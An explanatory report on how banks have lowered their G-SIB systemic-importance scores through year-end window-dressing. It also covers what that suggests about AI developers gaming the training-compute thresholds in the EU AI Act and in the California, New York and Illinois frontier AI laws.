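# Gaming AI Designation Thresholds: Lessons from Bank Window-Dressing

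## What are designation thresholds, and why might firms game them?

A designation threshold is a cutoff above which a bank or an AI model carries extra legal duties. Bank regulators adopted these thresholds after the 2008 financial crisis to identify banks whose failure could damage the world financial system. Lawmakers in the European Union and several US states have since adopted them for AI, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. In both fields, regulators cannot directly observe how much harm a failure could do, so they measure something that correlates with it. A firm near the threshold has a reason to lower that measurement, and it can sometimes do so without reducing the potential harm.

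Banks have been subject to designation thresholds for about a decade and report their figures every year, so economists have had time to study how they respond. The AI thresholds now in force took effect only in 2025 and 2026, so most predictions of how AI developers will behave near them rely on analogy with banks. The strength of that analogy depends on what each rule measures.

### The G-SIB score

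The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that agrees on common standards for national authorities to put into law. It calls a designated bank a global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, and its framework for these banks took effect in 2016. Each year the world's largest banks report 13 indicators of their activity, grouped into five equally weighted categories.

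| Category (20% each) | Indicators, with their weight in the score |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on borrowers abroad (10%); liabilities to lenders abroad (10%) |
| Interconnectedness | Assets held with other financial firms (6.67%); liabilities to them (6.67%); securities the bank has issued (6.67%) |
| Substitutability | Payments (6.67%); assets in custody for clients (6.67%); underwriting of shares and bonds (3.33%); trading volume (3.33%) |
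| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives (6.67%); securities held for trading or sale (6.67%); assets with no observable market price (6.67%) |

"Substitutability" refers to services that customers would struggle to obtain elsewhere if the bank failed. Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts, such as interest-rate swaps, that two parties make directly with each other rather than on an exchange. The indicator is their total notional amount, the face value used to calculate the payments, which is usually far larger than any sum that changes hands.

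The G-SIB score is the bank's weighted average share of worldwide activity across these indicators. If x is the bank's amount for an indicator, X the total for all the large banks in the sample, and w the indicator's weight, then

score = 10,000 × the sum over all 13 indicators of w × (x / X)

The factor of 10,000 expresses the result in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. A bank that accounts for 2% of the total on every indicator scores 200. The Committee also caps the substitutability category's contribution to the score, because a few banks dominate custody and payments.

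Every term in the sum is a share, so the score measures a bank against its peers. If all banks cut their derivatives by a tenth, no score changes. If only some do, the other banks' scores rise even though those banks have changed nothing.

Most of the indicators are stock figures, measured on a single date, the end of the year. Payments, underwriting and trading volume are flow figures, which are totals over the whole year. A bank can lower a stock figure by shrinking for that one day, but it has to do less business for months to lower a flow figure by much.

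The score then places the bank in a bucket, a range of scores that carries one capital surcharge.

| G-SIB score (basis points) | Capital surcharge (% of risk-weighted assets) |
|---|---|
| Below 130 | None |
| 130 to 229 | 1.0 |
| 230 to 329 | 1.5 |
| 330 to 429 | 2.0 |
| 430 to 529 | 2.5 |
| 530 to 629 | 3.5 |

Risk-weighted assets are the bank's assets after regulators scale each one by its riskiness, so a government bond counts for less than a business loan. The surcharge is shareholder-funded capital required on top of what every bank must hold. The Committee intended the highest bucket to stay empty, as a deterrent to further growth. Supervisors can also use their judgment to designate a bank that scores below 130, so a score under the cutoff makes designation unlikely but does not rule it out.

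### Counting training compute

The rules for AI models rest on a single indicator, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Chip makers quote a similar-looking figure, operations per second, but it measures speed rather than a total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A thousand of them would take about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and longer in practice, because chips in real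 training runs fall well short of their rated speed.

Developers can also estimate the total before they start, from the design of the model. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameter afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

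training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula leaves out some smaller computations. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those parameters.

Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard way to measure compute. They did not think the details critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, which would far outweigh small differences in method. That is reasonable for a model far above a cutoff, but for one a tenth below the EU's threshold, like the example above, the choice of method could determine whether the law applies.

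Heim and Koessler favor using compute because more of it tends to produce a more capable model, which can do more damage. Regulators can know the figure before a model is released, and outside parties such as cloud providers can check it. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small firms and universities. They consider the measure hard to circumvent, since a developer who trains with less compute will generally end up with a weaker and therefore less risky model. But they call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and would use a threshold only as a first filter, with closer tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

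Over time, developers can also train more capable models with the same amount of compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports research finding that better algorithms for language models are equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months. If that pace held for two years, a developer could achieve with 10^25 FLOP what once took about six times as much. Increasingly capable models can therefore stay below a fixed FLOP threshold even if no firm games it.

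### The AI thresholds in force in December 2026

The lowest of the current cutoffs is the European Union's. Its AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, those that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into their products. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. It must then

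- evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

These duties come on top of the documentation and copyright rules for general-purpose models in general. A provider may contest the presumption by arguing in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the cutoff if its capabilities or reach warrant it.

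The chapter has applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems. According to the National Law Review, the amendment did not change the timetable for the duties on general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk.

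People disagree about whether 10^25 is still the right threshold. The Commission can change it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that it adopts itself. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own firms. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, and that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months.

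California set its cutoff ten times higher. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) by the same developer. *California SB 53* (2025), the copy of the law in the policy database AGORA, covers anyone who has started training such a model and "intends to use" that much compute, so the duties can apply before the total reaches the cutoff. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk.

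The heavier duties depend on a revenue test. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must also

- publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks;
- summarize its risk assessments in its transparency reports;
- send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from its own internal use of its models.

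California may soon revise these definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the Governor's November 2026 proposals for much stronger rules, including state-set baseline standards for all AI companies and the authority to order an emergency shutdown. SB 53 remains the law while these are still proposals.

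New York's legislature replaced the text of its 2025 RAISE Act in 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same 10^26 cutoff as California, word for word, and the same revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the earlier version defined large developers by compute, and that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties tenfold, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York is stricter than California on some points. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and large ones must file a disclosure statement with a new state office and pay a share of its costs. As of December 2026, the act is not yet binding; it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

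Illinois followed in July 2026 with an act whose definitions and thresholds closely match those of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

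The United States has no such federal threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 figure as a trigger for reporting to the government. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in 2025, but the state laws still use the figure.

### Why a cutoff creates an incentive

A bank with $800 billion of risk-weighted assets and a score of 231 would face a surcharge of 1.5%, or $12 billion of capital. If its score were 229, the surcharge would be 1.0%, or $8 billion. A difference of two basis points, less than 1% of the score, therefore changes the bank's capital requirement by $4 billion. The bank keeps the $4 billion and can lend it out, but the money has to come from shareholders, who expect a higher return than depositors or bondholders do. The bank bears that extra cost every year.

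Derivatives have a weight of 6.67% in the formula, so to shed the two points through derivatives alone, the bank would have to reduce its share of the worldwide total by 30 basis points, say from 4.0% to 3.7%. Total exposures have three times the weight, so a reduction of 10 basis points in the bank's share would be enough. A bank that scores 280 would gain nothing from either step because it would stay in the same bucket. The incentive is therefore strong near the thresholds and weak in the middle of a bucket. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) used this contrast in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* to show that banks do respond to the incentive.

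The AI thresholds work the same way but have fewer steps. If the earlier model with 100 billion parameters is trained on 15 trillion tokens, it takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and its provider doesn't have to notify the Commission on account of compute. With 17 trillion tokens, it takes 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP and all the systemic-risk duties apply, even though users would struggle to tell the two models apart.

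The EU has no further threshold above 10^25, whereas banks face another one above every bucket but the last. A developer whose model is at 10^27 would have to give up 99% of its training compute to avoid designation, and would presumably rather accept the duties. The temptation to game the threshold falls on developers whose models would land close to it anyway. If Bertuzzi's sources were right that tens of models were about to cross it in 2026, many models are near the EU's threshold. In the three states, the revenue test adds a second cutoff, since a developer with $490 million in revenue has much lighter duties than one with $510 million, regardless of what their models can do.

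The AI figure is also absolute, whereas a bank's G-SIB score depends in part on what its rivals do. A bank learns its final score only when the Committee has everyone's data. A developer can calculate its total in advance from the size of the model and the training data, which makes it easier to aim just below a threshold.

### Three ways to stay below the line

A firm can stay under a threshold by actually being smaller. A bank may sell a trading business for good, and a developer may train a smaller model or use less training data. Regulators have little reason to object. With banks, they partly want this result, since a bank that shrinks to avoid the surcharge becomes less dangerous to the system, which is why the Committee tied the surcharge to size. Heim and Koessler have this kind of reduction in mind for AI when they call compute hard to circumvent. But, as the point about algorithms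 above implies, a model trained with less compute is weaker only if the methods stay the same.

A firm can also shift activity, in time or between entities, so that less of it is measured while the total stays the same. Banks do this through window-dressing, temporarily reducing a measured figure around a known reporting date and restoring it afterwards. Each transaction may be lawful and each reported number true, but in 2018 the Basel Committee called the practice "unacceptable" because it defeats the purpose of the measurement. AI developers gain less from timing because training compute accumulates, so an operation performed in March still counts in December. They could instead exploit the boundaries that determine which runs belong to one model and which companies count as one developer. The state laws partly address this by adding up affiliates' revenue, but their compute clause has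 no equivalent wording and refers only to what "the developer" applies to an earlier model.

The remaining option is to misreport, either by giving the authorities a false figure or by not reporting at all. This is clearly illegal where a duty to report exists, but catching it requires a record that the firm does not control. Auditors and resident supervisors see banks' books, whereas AI developers largely classify themselves. In the EU, a provider above the threshold must notify the Commission, but one that wrongly concludes it is below the threshold will not. The California and New York statutes require transparency reports to include details such as a model's release date and supported languages, but not its training compute. California's legislature seems to have seen this weakness, because it requires the Department of Technology to consider whether parties other than the developer can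 verify that a model is covered when it reviews the definitions.

These responses call for different remedies, but each can produce bunching, an unusual concentration of firms or models just below a cutoff. A regulator who sees a cluster of models at 9 × 10^24 FLOP knows that developers care about the threshold, but not whether they trained less, divided the work or gave a false count. To find out, the regulator needs information beyond the reported figure, such as the same firm's activity on other dates, its affiliates' accounts or the records of the company that supplied the computers.

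## What did banks do at year-end to lower their scores?

Many large banks shrink in December and grow back in the new year. G-SIBs do this more than other banks, and those whose scores are usually just below a bucket threshold do it most. The clearest changes are in over-the-counter derivatives, because banks can cancel offsetting contracts, which reduces the notional amount but leaves their risk about the same. The G-SIB rules account for about half of the December fall in these contracts, according to the most thorough estimate.

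Banks were shrinking at reporting dates long before the G-SIB rules existed. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021) report in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* that regulators and newspaper columnists accused American banks of it after the Civil War. A bank that shrinks in December is therefore not necessarily responding to the surcharge, and much of the research tries to establish how much the new rules increased the practice.

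### What a temporary cut is worth

Take a bank with a score of 240 and €500 billion of risk-weighted assets. Its surcharge is 1.5%, or €7.5 billion of capital. It holds 7% of the derivatives in the worldwide sample, a share of 700 basis points, and shortly before the end of the year it cuts its contracts by a quarter. Its share falls by 175 basis points, to 525. Derivatives have a weight of 6.67%, so

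fall in score = 6.67% × 175 ≈ 11.7 basis points

The score drops to 228.3, just under the 230 threshold. The surcharge falls to 1.0%, or €5 billion, which reduces the bank's required capital by €2.5 billion. The bank can rebuild its derivatives in January, but the lower surcharge applies for at least a year.

This calculation treats the worldwide total as fixed, but the total includes the bank's own contracts and shrinks a little when the bank cuts them. Allowing for that, the score falls by 11.0 points, which is still enough. Cuts by other banks matter more. If they all cut their derivatives by 5% too, the bank's share would fall only to 561 basis points and its score to 230.7, leaving it in the higher bucket. No bank knows in December how far its rivals are cutting, so a bank that wants to be safe has to cut more than it seems to need. Naylor and colleagues saw signs of this in their data,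 where, among banks just under a threshold, those that shrank most seemed to aim for a healthy margin below it.

### How far scores fell in Europe

The Basel Committee calculates scores once a year, from year-end figures, so there is no official September or March score to compare with December's. Garcia and colleagues estimated the missing quarterly scores. Using supervisory data on 166 EU banks from the end of 2014 to early 2020, they matched items in the banks' quarterly reports to ten of the twelve indicators then in use. They could not match the other two, payments and underwriting, because those are annual totals. They also needed the worldwide total for each indicator in each quarter, so they assumed that it moved in a straight line from one year-end to the next.

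On average, every bank's score fell by about 5 basis points in the fourth quarter. Scores fell another 4 points for banks large enough to report their indicators to the Basel Committee, and a further 12 for G-SIBs. The total decline for a G-SIB was about 20 basis points, a fifth of the width of a bucket, though some G-SIBs' scores fell by more than 70.

Garcia and colleagues then looked for banks that would have been in a higher bucket on their September or March figures than on their official December ones. They found 13 among the 32 banks that reported to the Committee every year. Ten of these would have moved up a bucket in at least one year, and the other three would have become G-SIBs. They estimated the capital relief at more than €31 billion a year, using the banks' risk-weighted assets in early 2020. That sum covers all 13 banks, although no more than ten of them changed bucket in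 any one year. Every year from 2015 to 2019, the same six banks were in a higher bucket in September, dropped out of it in December and were back by March. Such a regular pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could have a seasonal cause.

Thirteen banks is the top of the range, because some of the apparent falls between an estimated September score and an official December score could be estimation error. The estimates can be checked only at year-end, when official scores exist, and for a typical G-SIB the ratio between the two varied by about 7% from year to year. On a score of 240 that is 17 points, nearly as large as the average dip. When Garcia and colleagues used estimates for all the quarters, the count fell from 13 banks to nine.

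The straight-line assumption could also exaggerate the result. If banks outside the EU shrank in December too, the worldwide total was higher in September than the straight line implies, so the EU banks' shares of it were smaller. In the harshest of the four main scenarios that Garcia and colleagues tested, the worldwide total drops by 15% in the last quarter of each year. Using estimated scores throughout, they found that five banks still moved to a lower bucket, and one of those five avoided designation.

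The evidence that banks escaped designation is weaker than the figure of three suggests. Only one of the three fell below 130 in December and then rose above it again. Another was above 130 in September but not in the following March, so it may have been shrinking. The third was above 130 only in March, so it may have been growing. The evidence that banks moved between buckets is much stronger, because many returned to the higher bucket within three months.

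These estimates may also be too low, because banks reduce some of their activity before every quarterly reporting date. The September and March figures are therefore lower than the levels between reporting dates, and a study that compares one quarter-end with another misses the part of the drop that happens at both.

*Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2022) reached similar conclusions. Garcia and colleagues report that an earlier version, on about half as many banks, put the December fall at 3 basis points for reporting banks and another 8 for G-SIBs. Behn and colleagues found larger effects at banks with more to gain and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. Since scores are relative, when some banks shrink for a few days, a rival that cannot easily do the same looks more important than it is.

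### The same pattern in the United States and elsewhere

The Federal Reserve calculates two scores for US banks. The "method 1" score closely follows the Basel formula and determines whether a bank is a G-SIB. The "method 2" score replaces the substitutability indicators with a measure of how much the bank relies on short-term borrowing in financial markets. Each score has its own table of surcharges, and the higher surcharge applies, which in practice has been the one from method 2.

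*How Do Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2021) compares the eight US G-SIBs with 19 other large US banks. In the fourth quarter, the G-SIBs' method 1 scores fell by about 3% relative to those of the other banks, and their method 2 scores fell by 4 to 5%. The paper gives the example of method 2 scores from 530 to 629, where the surcharge is 3.0%. A bank that starts the year between 530 and 554 would end it below 530, which lowers its surcharge to 2.5%. A bank that starts higher in the range would lose a similar percentage of its score, but its surcharge would stay at 3.0%.

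The list of US G-SIBs did not change during the period, so none of the eight escaped designation by window-dressing. The lowest method 1 score among them was 138, close to the threshold of 130. US banks outside the group never scored above 62. American banks therefore gained at most a lower surcharge from window-dressing in these years.

Derivatives were the only indicator to show a statistically significant fall, meaning one too large to put down to chance. They dropped by 12% relative to the other banks. Berry and colleagues correctly predicted that indicators averaged over a quarter or a year would not dip. But most indicators measured on a single date did not dip significantly either, so this result only weakly supports their explanation.

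The US score data became quarterly only in 2016, the year the surcharge arrived, so they cannot show whether the year-end dips began earlier. Data on interest-rate derivatives, by far the largest kind, go back further. Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*, used filings dating back to 1996 to separate the earlier seasonal pattern from what came after. Once the surcharge was in force, G-SIBs' interest-rate swaps fell by about 10% in the fourth quarter relative to other banks', and their forward contracts (agreements to trade later at a price set now) fell by about 24%. Options showed no significant change. This is better evidence than the scores alone, because a seasonal habit dating from the 1990s would have appeared in both periods.

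At year-end, G-SIBs cut the exposures behind their surcharges by roughly twice as much as other banks did, then reversed the cuts early the next year, according to *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?* (Pliszka and Schlam, 2025). This study, the most recent, covers large international banks from several jurisdictions over eight years. It found the strongest effect at G-SIBs that were near a bucket threshold or already had a high surcharge. An earlier summary of the research, the Bundesbank's *How the design of own funds requirements can influence banks' behaviour* (2024), lists the exposures: total assets, debt securities issued, derivatives, assets without an observable market price, and securities held for trading or sale.

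The banks in the comparison group also shrank, by about half as much as the G-SIBs, although most of them had no G-SIB surcharge to reduce. Something other than the surcharge must be lowering year-end activity.

### Linking the dip to the surcharge

Comparing G-SIBs with other banks cannot fully separate the effect of the surcharge from these other causes, because G-SIBs tend to do more trading and regulators introduced several new rules for them around the same time. Naylor and colleagues therefore sorted banks by their distance from a bucket threshold, because the incentive to shrink depends on that distance. A tax deadline or a holiday lull should affect banks near a threshold and banks far from one in the same way.

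They combined this with a comparison over time called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in one group after a new rule and subtracts the change in another group over the same period. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, the remainder is the rule's effect.

Naylor and colleagues used confidential data from 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions, from 2010 to mid-2022, which covered about 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives. The "just below" group was 15 banks whose scores were typically between 0 and 40 basis points under a threshold. Eleven of them had been G-SIBs at some point. The other 55 banks, including 13 that had been G-SIBs, were above a threshold or far from one. For US banks, they measured distance from the threshold on the method 2 scale.

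They measured each bank's dip by comparing the fourth quarter with the quarters on either side:

window-dressing (%) = 100 × [(Q3 − Q4) + (next Q1 − Q4)] / [0.5 × (Q3 + next Q1)]

Suppose a bank's derivatives go from 100 in September to 90 in December and back to 100 in March. The fall is 10, the rebound is 10, and the average of the outer quarters is 100, so the formula gives 20%. A bank that shrinks steadily, from 100 to 90 to 80, gets zero, because its fall in one quarter cancels its fall in the next. The formula therefore detects temporary cuts but not lasting ones, and it counts each temporary cut twice, once on the way down and once on the way up. The bank in the earlier example, which cut its derivatives by a quarter and then restored them, would get 50%.

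Before 2016, average window-dressing on this measure was about 5% both for banks just below a threshold and for banks far from one or above one. Afterwards it stayed at about that level for the second group, but for banks just below a threshold it rose to more than 20% in 2019 and was still nearly 15% in the next two years. Naylor and colleagues found a difference of 8 percentage points after adjusting for the banks' size, capital, type of business and country, and for whether the G-SIB surcharge or a domestic one determined their requirement. The difference rose to 11 points when they kept only banks with more than €800 billion in assets, so it is unlikely that small banks in the comparison group were distorting the result.

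When the gap is estimated separately for each year, the groups did not differ significantly from 2011 to 2015, as the method requires. The gap was significant in 2017, 2018 and 2019, but not in 2020 or 2021, when it was about 5 points. Naylor and colleagues suggest that the lack of significance in the last two years is partly due to keeping each bank in the same group throughout. The number of banks just below a threshold fell from 16 in 2017 to seven in 2021, so many banks in the near-threshold group no longer had much reason to shrink.

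### How large is the effect in money?

Naylor and colleagues estimate the G-SIB effect at around €30 trillion of derivatives a year, or 5% of the world total. They calculated this as 8% of the €351 trillion that the just-below banks held in mid-2022, which is €28 trillion. These are notional amounts, so far less money than that left the market.

The formula counts each dip twice, so an increase of 8 points on Naylor and colleagues' measure corresponds to a year-end level only about 4% lower, or €14 trillion. They also tried three measures that count the fall only once, and these gave effects of 6 to 8%, or €21 to €28 trillion. The evidence therefore supports an effect between €14 trillion and €28 trillion, and their rounded figure is at the upper end. The double counting does not affect their other main conclusion, that the G-SIB rules explain about half of the year-end fall, because it inflates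 the total fall and the G-SIB part equally.

Other banks do not seem to have taken over the business that the just-below banks gave up in December. Doing so would have made their own year-end dips smaller after 2016, but those dips did not shrink.

### How sensitive is the result to the definition of "just below"?

The result depends on which banks count as close to a threshold. Naylor and colleagues chose their 40-point range after looking at a chart of where the largest dips occurred, which makes a strong result more likely. They also reported results for other ranges.

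| Scores that count as close to a threshold (basis points) | Extra window-dressing after 2016 (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 below to 0 | 8 | Yes |
| 30 below to 0 | 12 | Yes |
| 25 below to 5 above | 8 | Yes |
| 25 below to 25 above | 4 | No |
| 20 below to 15 above | 0 | No |

The effect disappears when the group includes many banks above the threshold. Naylor and colleagues suggest that this is because supervisors can use their judgment to move a bank back up if it dips just under a threshold, so a bank that starts above one may expect to gain nothing by shrinking and accept the higher surcharge. That is plausible, and it fits the stronger effect in the range from 30 points below the threshold up to the threshold itself. But it is an explanation after the fact. A simple theory of the incentive would have predicted that a bank 5 points above a threshold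 would be among the keenest to shrink, because a small cut could save it billions. The bank in the worked example was 10 points above, and such banks appear to shrink less often than the arithmetic would suggest.

Another difficulty is that they sorted banks by their official scores, which are year-end figures and so already reflect any window-dressing. A bank that normally scores 240 but cuts its score to 225 every December appears in the data as just below a threshold. To some extent, then, banks are in that group because they window-dress, which makes the size of the effect harder to interpret. This does not remove the connection with the surcharge, because a bank that shrank in December for an unrelated reason would be no more likely to end up just under a threshold than anywhere else in the bucket.

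### Repos

Naylor and colleagues also studied repos, or repurchase agreements, in which a bank borrows money by selling a security and promising to buy it back, often the next day. Repos have no indicator of their own but contribute to several, including claims and liabilities between financial firms. The estimated effect, 13 percentage points, was larger than for derivatives but much less certain. It was only marginally significant in the full sample and not significant among the larger banks alone. Without the adjustments for size and type of business, the just-below banks cut their repos by less than the others.

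Quarterly data may be too coarse to show what banks do in the repo market, where they can end a loan overnight. Bassi, Behn and colleagues (2023) used daily records of individual transactions, according to a research review by Naylor and colleagues. In the last four days of the year, G-SIBs close to a threshold reduced the repos that appear on their balance sheets but maintained those that do not. G-SIBs far from a threshold maintained both. A drop in customers' demand probably would not depend on how a bank accounts for its repos, so the pattern is specific evidence of window-dressing. But the study covers only six G-SIBs, three in each group, and its records begin after the surcharge took effect. With so few banks, some other difference between the two groups could have produced the same result.

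### Could something else explain the dip?

Banks may shrink in December because their customers prefer to hold cash at the end of the year. According to Garcia and colleagues, Kotomin and Winters (2006) argued that banks passively follow this preference. This could well explain the part of the dip that all banks share. It explains less well why the dip differs between banks, because customers of banks just below a threshold would have had to change their habits around 2016 while customers of other banks did not.

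Other rules are a more serious alternative explanation. Bank levies, stress tests, published accounts and contributions to the EU's fund for winding up failed banks can all depend on year-end figures. The leverage ratio can too. It compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, which gives the bank a reason to shrink at the end of every quarter. In the transaction data that Bassi and colleagues used, EU banks' repos fell by about 12.5% at an ordinary quarter-end and by 25% at year-end. Something particular to December must cause the additional fall, but the G-SIB score is only one possibility.

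Some of the evidence researchers give for the G-SIB explanation fits these other rules equally well. Garcia and colleagues found that G-SIBs with little capital to spare cut their scores by an extra 22 to 27 basis points, and by about 37 if they were short on both of the capital ratios tested. Such a bank has more reason to want a lower surcharge, but shrinking also improves its capital ratios directly, so it would have a motive to shrink even if the G-SIB score did not exist.

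A better test uses the surcharges that countries impose on banks important to their own economies. For most of the period studied, a bank with both a domestic and a G-SIB surcharge had to meet only the higher one. If the domestic one was higher, moving down a G-SIB bucket did not reduce the bank's total surcharge. Naylor and colleagues found that such banks did shrink less on average in their worldwide data. Garcia and colleagues estimated that the dip was about 10 basis points smaller for EU G-SIBs in this position, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

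To explain the main result of Naylor and colleagues, another cause would have to reduce activity at year-end, affect mostly banks just below a threshold, and begin when the G-SIB surcharge did. Customers' habits and most other rules meet the first condition, and some rules from the same period also meet the third. It is hard to think of a cause that meets the second, because the thresholds matter only within the G-SIB framework. However, the banks just below a threshold also had, on average, more than twice the assets of the others and more than four times the derivatives. The adjustments for size and the separate test on the largest banks address much of that difference, but 15 banks are a small group for such a conclusion.

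### The banks' reply

The Financial Services Forum, the trade group of the eight US G-SIBs, disputes that the data show systematic window-dressing. It looked at the percentage change in US banks' scores between the third and fourth quarters of each year from 2018 to 2023. G-SIBs' scores sometimes fell, but they also rose in a significant number of cases. The Forum argues that one cannot attribute these changes to the surcharge, because the scores of other banks, which have no surcharge to avoid, also moved in both directions. It points instead to tax planning, year-end accounting and the renewal of customer contracts.

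The Forum is right that a fall in a score does not reveal a motive. Its evidence counts against the claim that every G-SIB shrinks every year, but none of the studies above makes that claim. Berry and colleagues found an average fall of 3 to 5% relative to other banks, which is consistent with many individual increases. The Forum also grouped all eight banks together regardless of their distance from a threshold, but a bank in the middle of a bucket has no reason to prevent its score from rising. Its data start after the surcharge came in, so they cannot show what changed when it did. The Forum also did not check whether scores recovered in the first quarter, which would distinguish window-dressing from ordinary shrinkage.

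The Forum also objects that regulators' research ignored other causes of year-end changes. That criticism applies to a simple comparison between September and December, but not to the work by Naylor and colleagues, who designed their study to address this problem. The Forum's members also have a stake in the answer, because the Forum was arguing against proposals that would make them calculate their indicators daily.

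Research from within the Federal Reserve is a more neutral source of doubt. Migueis and Peirce (2025) examined whether the surcharge led G-SIBs to reduce the systemic risk of their activities, and found "limited evidence" that they managed those activities to avoid a higher surcharge. International banks near a threshold had slower growth in borrowing from other financial firms, in underwriting and in securities held for trading or sale. Their derivatives, the indicator with the clearest December dip, did not grow more slowly. These findings are compatible with the December dips, because a bank that cuts its derivatives by the same proportion every December and restores them every January can keep its surcharge down for years without becoming any smaller.

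Motive matters less to the regulator than the dispute suggests. Torstensson and Welz (2023), in *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework*, point out that seasonal changes and deliberate window-dressing both distort a score based on a single date. If a bank scores 240 for most of the year and 228 on 31 December, its surcharge is too low for the risk it usually poses, whether its managers or its customers caused the fall.

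## Which bank figures were easiest to adjust, and how did regulators respond?

At year-end, G-SIBs made their largest cuts in positions they could rebuild within days or weeks: loans to and deposits from other financial firms, and over-the-counter derivatives. The amounts of bonds they had issued and of assets without a market price hardly changed. Regulators have mainly responded by proposing to replace year-end figures with averages over the year, which would remove most of the benefit of shrinking for a few days. The Basel Committee published final amendments against window-dressing in October 2026, and in early December the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize its own rule.

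### How far each indicator fell

Garcia and colleagues estimated the year-end change for each of the ten indicators they could follow through the year. The table shows how much further each one fell at EU G-SIBs than at the other banks that report to the Basel Committee. Multiplying each fall by the indicator's weight gives the effect on the G-SIB score.

| Indicator | Extra fall in share of worldwide total (basis points) | As % of the average G-SIB's share | Effect on score (points) | Statistically significant? |
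|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets held with other financial firms | 54 | 11 | −3.6 | Yes |
| Liabilities to other financial firms | 35 | 8 | −2.3 | Yes |
| Over-the-counter derivatives | 26 | 9 | −1.7 | Yes |
| Securities held for trading or sale | 16 | 3 | −1.1 | No |
| Liabilities to lenders abroad | 12 | 4 | −1.2 | Marginally |
| Claims on borrowers abroad | 11 | 3 | −1.1 | Marginally |
| Assets in custody | 5 | 4 | −0.3 | No |
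| Total exposures | 4 | 2 | −0.8 | Marginally |
| Assets with no observable market price | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | No |
| Securities the bank has issued | −1 (a rise) | −1 | +0.1 | No |

The effects add up to about 12 points, which matches the extra fall in the overall score. Half of those points come from lending and borrowing between financial firms, although those two indicators carry only 13% of the weight. Derivatives account for about a seventh. Total exposures have the largest weight but account for less than a point, because they cover nearly everything a bank does and a cut in one business barely changes the total.

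The order of the top three is uncertain because there were only 13 G-SIBs, and they behaved very differently from one another. The true extra fall could plausibly lie between 11 and 97 basis points for assets held with financial firms, and between 9 and 44 for derivatives. The US and worldwide studies by Berry and colleagues and by Naylor and colleagues give more support to derivatives.

### How a bank shrinks for a few days

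Many loans between financial firms last only one night. A bank can cut them without selling anything or breaking a contract by letting them expire on the last working day of December and lending again in January. It can also reduce its liabilities by turning away deposits from financial firms, or offering them a poor interest rate, until January. Garcia and colleagues note that banks can wind down these positions quickly and at limited cost.

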